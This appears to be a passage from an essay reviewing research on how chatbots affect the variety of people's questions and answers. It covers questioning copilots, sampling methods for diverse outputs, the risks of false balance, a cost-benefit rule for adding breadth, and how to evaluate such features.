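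A chatbot that asks questions instead of answering them can backfire. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a yes-or-no health question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group saw ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI summary that the researchers deliberately made wrong, and a third had the wrong summary plus a "copilot" that coached them in judging sources.

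| | Search results only | With wrong summary | With wrong summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| People who opened any result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |

The copilot had no significant effect on the number of queries. Bink and colleagues also report no significant difference in the number of results viewed, but their averages seem to leave out people who opened none. Counting everyone, the averages work out at 1.70 results with search alone, 1.21 with the wrong summary, and 0.69 with both the wrong summary and the copilot. People spent about three minutes talking to the copilot, usually before they searched. One wrote, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". These conversations seem to have replaced reading.

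The nine-point difference in correct answers between the two groups with a wrong summary could easily be due to chance. People also had little reason to explore, since each question had one right answer.

Questions from a chatbot may work better when people are looking for ideas. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Ideas were 0.76 standard deviations more varied when the chatbot offered analogies and asked questions than when it rewrote people's ideas. But they were no more varied than the ideas of people who used an ordinary chatbot, and the questions made the task feel more demanding.

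### Making the model's answers more varied

Models can also give more varied answers without any change to the interface. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that answers are similar partly because the people who rate them during training tend to prefer familiar text. Verbalized sampling works around this by having the model list several answers with a probability for each. The system then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

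Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers to simple questions when it listed up to 50 answers, and 84% when it also gave probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well either way. An even simpler method is to put random words before the request. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports that this increased the number of different items in lists from every model tested.

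These methods can increase variety across answers without making any single answer broader, so each person may still see a narrow one. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (2026) describes DAST, a method with the same limitation. It makes the answers in a set differ more but leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, so a person who reads only one is no more likely to see something unusual.

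To help one person, the system has to put the variety into one answer. It could show the whole list, or developers could train the model to cover several defensible views, which is the aim of *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

Few studies of these methods include evidence about users. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people compared answers to 18 prompts and mostly agreed that the retrained model's answers were more diverse. This confirms that readers can notice the variety, but it doesn't show that the variety changes what they do.

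Two experiments measured variety in what people wrote with AI, but not in what they asked next. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) found that essays by different writers contained more varied ideas when each writer had two assistants with different roles than when each had one general assistant. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and AI polished the wording. An assistant that waits for the user's ideas might therefore preserve more variety than one that offers a broader list.

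### What breadth costs

A broad answer is either longer or shallower. A 250-word answer that covers eight causes of bad sleep has about 31 words for each, which may be too few to act on.

Breadth can also create false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. The paper cites evidence that false claims can sway readers even alongside a fact-check, so labelling the weaker view as false may not be enough. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not drift towards false balance when users expressed doubt about climate science. But an instruction to cover pros and cons, like the one in the chatbot study, might produce it.

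For this reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring two things together:

coverage = defensible views included / all defensible views

validity = defensible views included / all views included.

Suppose bad sleep has eight real causes, and an answer lists six of them plus four unsupported ones. Its coverage is 75% (six of eight), but its validity is only 60% (six of ten). The four unsupported causes would still raise its diversity score.

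When a question has only one right answer, a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked models for five answers to such questions. Models given general instructions to be diverse produced about two different answers on average. The leading commercial models consistently gave one answer when they first identified the type of question and then followed instructions for that type. They identified the type correctly about 85% of the time, and smaller open models only about half the time, so this safeguard will sometimes fail.

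Finally, broad answers can distract people who want to focus. Someone who drinks six cups of coffee a day and asks about green tea may not want to read about snoring again. How the system offers the alternative matters. In Xie and Qi's social media feed experiment, people did not feel less in control when the AI started the conversation, although the study had 28 participants and could have missed a moderate effect.

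### When to add breadth

A chatbot should add a point to an answer if

p × b > c + q × h,

where p is the chance that the point is both relevant and new to the reader, b is its benefit in that case, c is the cost of reading it, q is the chance that it is wrong or misleading, and h is the harm if it is.

Suppose a sentence about breathing disorders takes 7.5 seconds to read and is almost certainly accurate. If it helps one bad sleeper in 20, it is worth including as long as it saves that person more than two and a half minutes. A sentence of the same length about a cause that affects one bad sleeper in 10,000 would have to save that person about 21 hours. Nobody can calculate these values for every answer, but a few defaults follow from them.

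| Type of question | What to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Nothing | When does this shop close? |
| One right answer, several methods | The method | How many divisors does 196 have? |
| Several good answers | The main options or causes | Why do I sleep badly? |
| Strong scientific consensus | The explanation and evidence, not fringe views | Do people cause climate change? |
| A deliberate request for detail | Nothing, but offer a broader answer | Which green tea has the least caffeine? |

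Safety information belongs in every answer where it is relevant. For everything else, Urminsky suggests making it easy to switch between narrow and broad answers, which would let people correct a bad default. He also cautions that breadth helps only if the added information is as good as the rest.

### Checking that a remedy worked

A cue or a broad answer can change the very next question simply because people respond to what is on the screen. A company or researcher could do the following to find out whether they have reduced the narrowing.

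1. **Measure a baseline.** Record people's ordinary questions before anyone gets the feature. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) did something similar by comparing the variety of stories with that of outlines people had written before they had access to AI. The researchers suspected that their measure worked less well on outlines, so the baseline should consist of the same kind of text as the outcome.
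2. **Keep a comparison group, and check for spillovers.** *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a useful design. Researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 physicians and gave a chatbot to a random half of those physicians' patients. The other 62 physicians had no patients with the chatbot. Comparing patients without the chatbot across the two groups of physicians shows whether its effects spread. A company could likewise choose workplaces at random, then turn the feature on for half the people in each.
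3. **Count later, unprompted questions.** As in the trial of broad and narrow answers, use the questions that open new conversations, with enough users to detect a small effect. Replies to cues don't count.
4. **Measure individual and collective diversity.** A feature can raise one while lowering the other.
5. **Test accuracy.** Include questions with one right answer and questions on settled science, and check both the system's answers and what people believe afterwards. Decide in advance how large an increase in errors would rule the feature out.
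6. **Remove the feature and keep measuring.** Kumar and colleagues did this in a maths experiment. People who had practised with an AI tutor and two error-prone AI "peers" later solved 65% of similar problems on their own, compared with 42% of people who had practised without AI. The physician study continued to track patients for months after its chatbot trial ended.

Suppose we measure the chance that two of a person's questions are on different topics, and that the group given the feature and the comparison group both start at 0.60. With the feature on, the first group rises to 0.66 and the comparison group to 0.62, so the effect is 0.04. A month after the feature is removed, the scores are 0.63 and 0.62, so a quarter of the effect remains. This suggests that the feature mostly works while it is on and that the company would have to keep it running.
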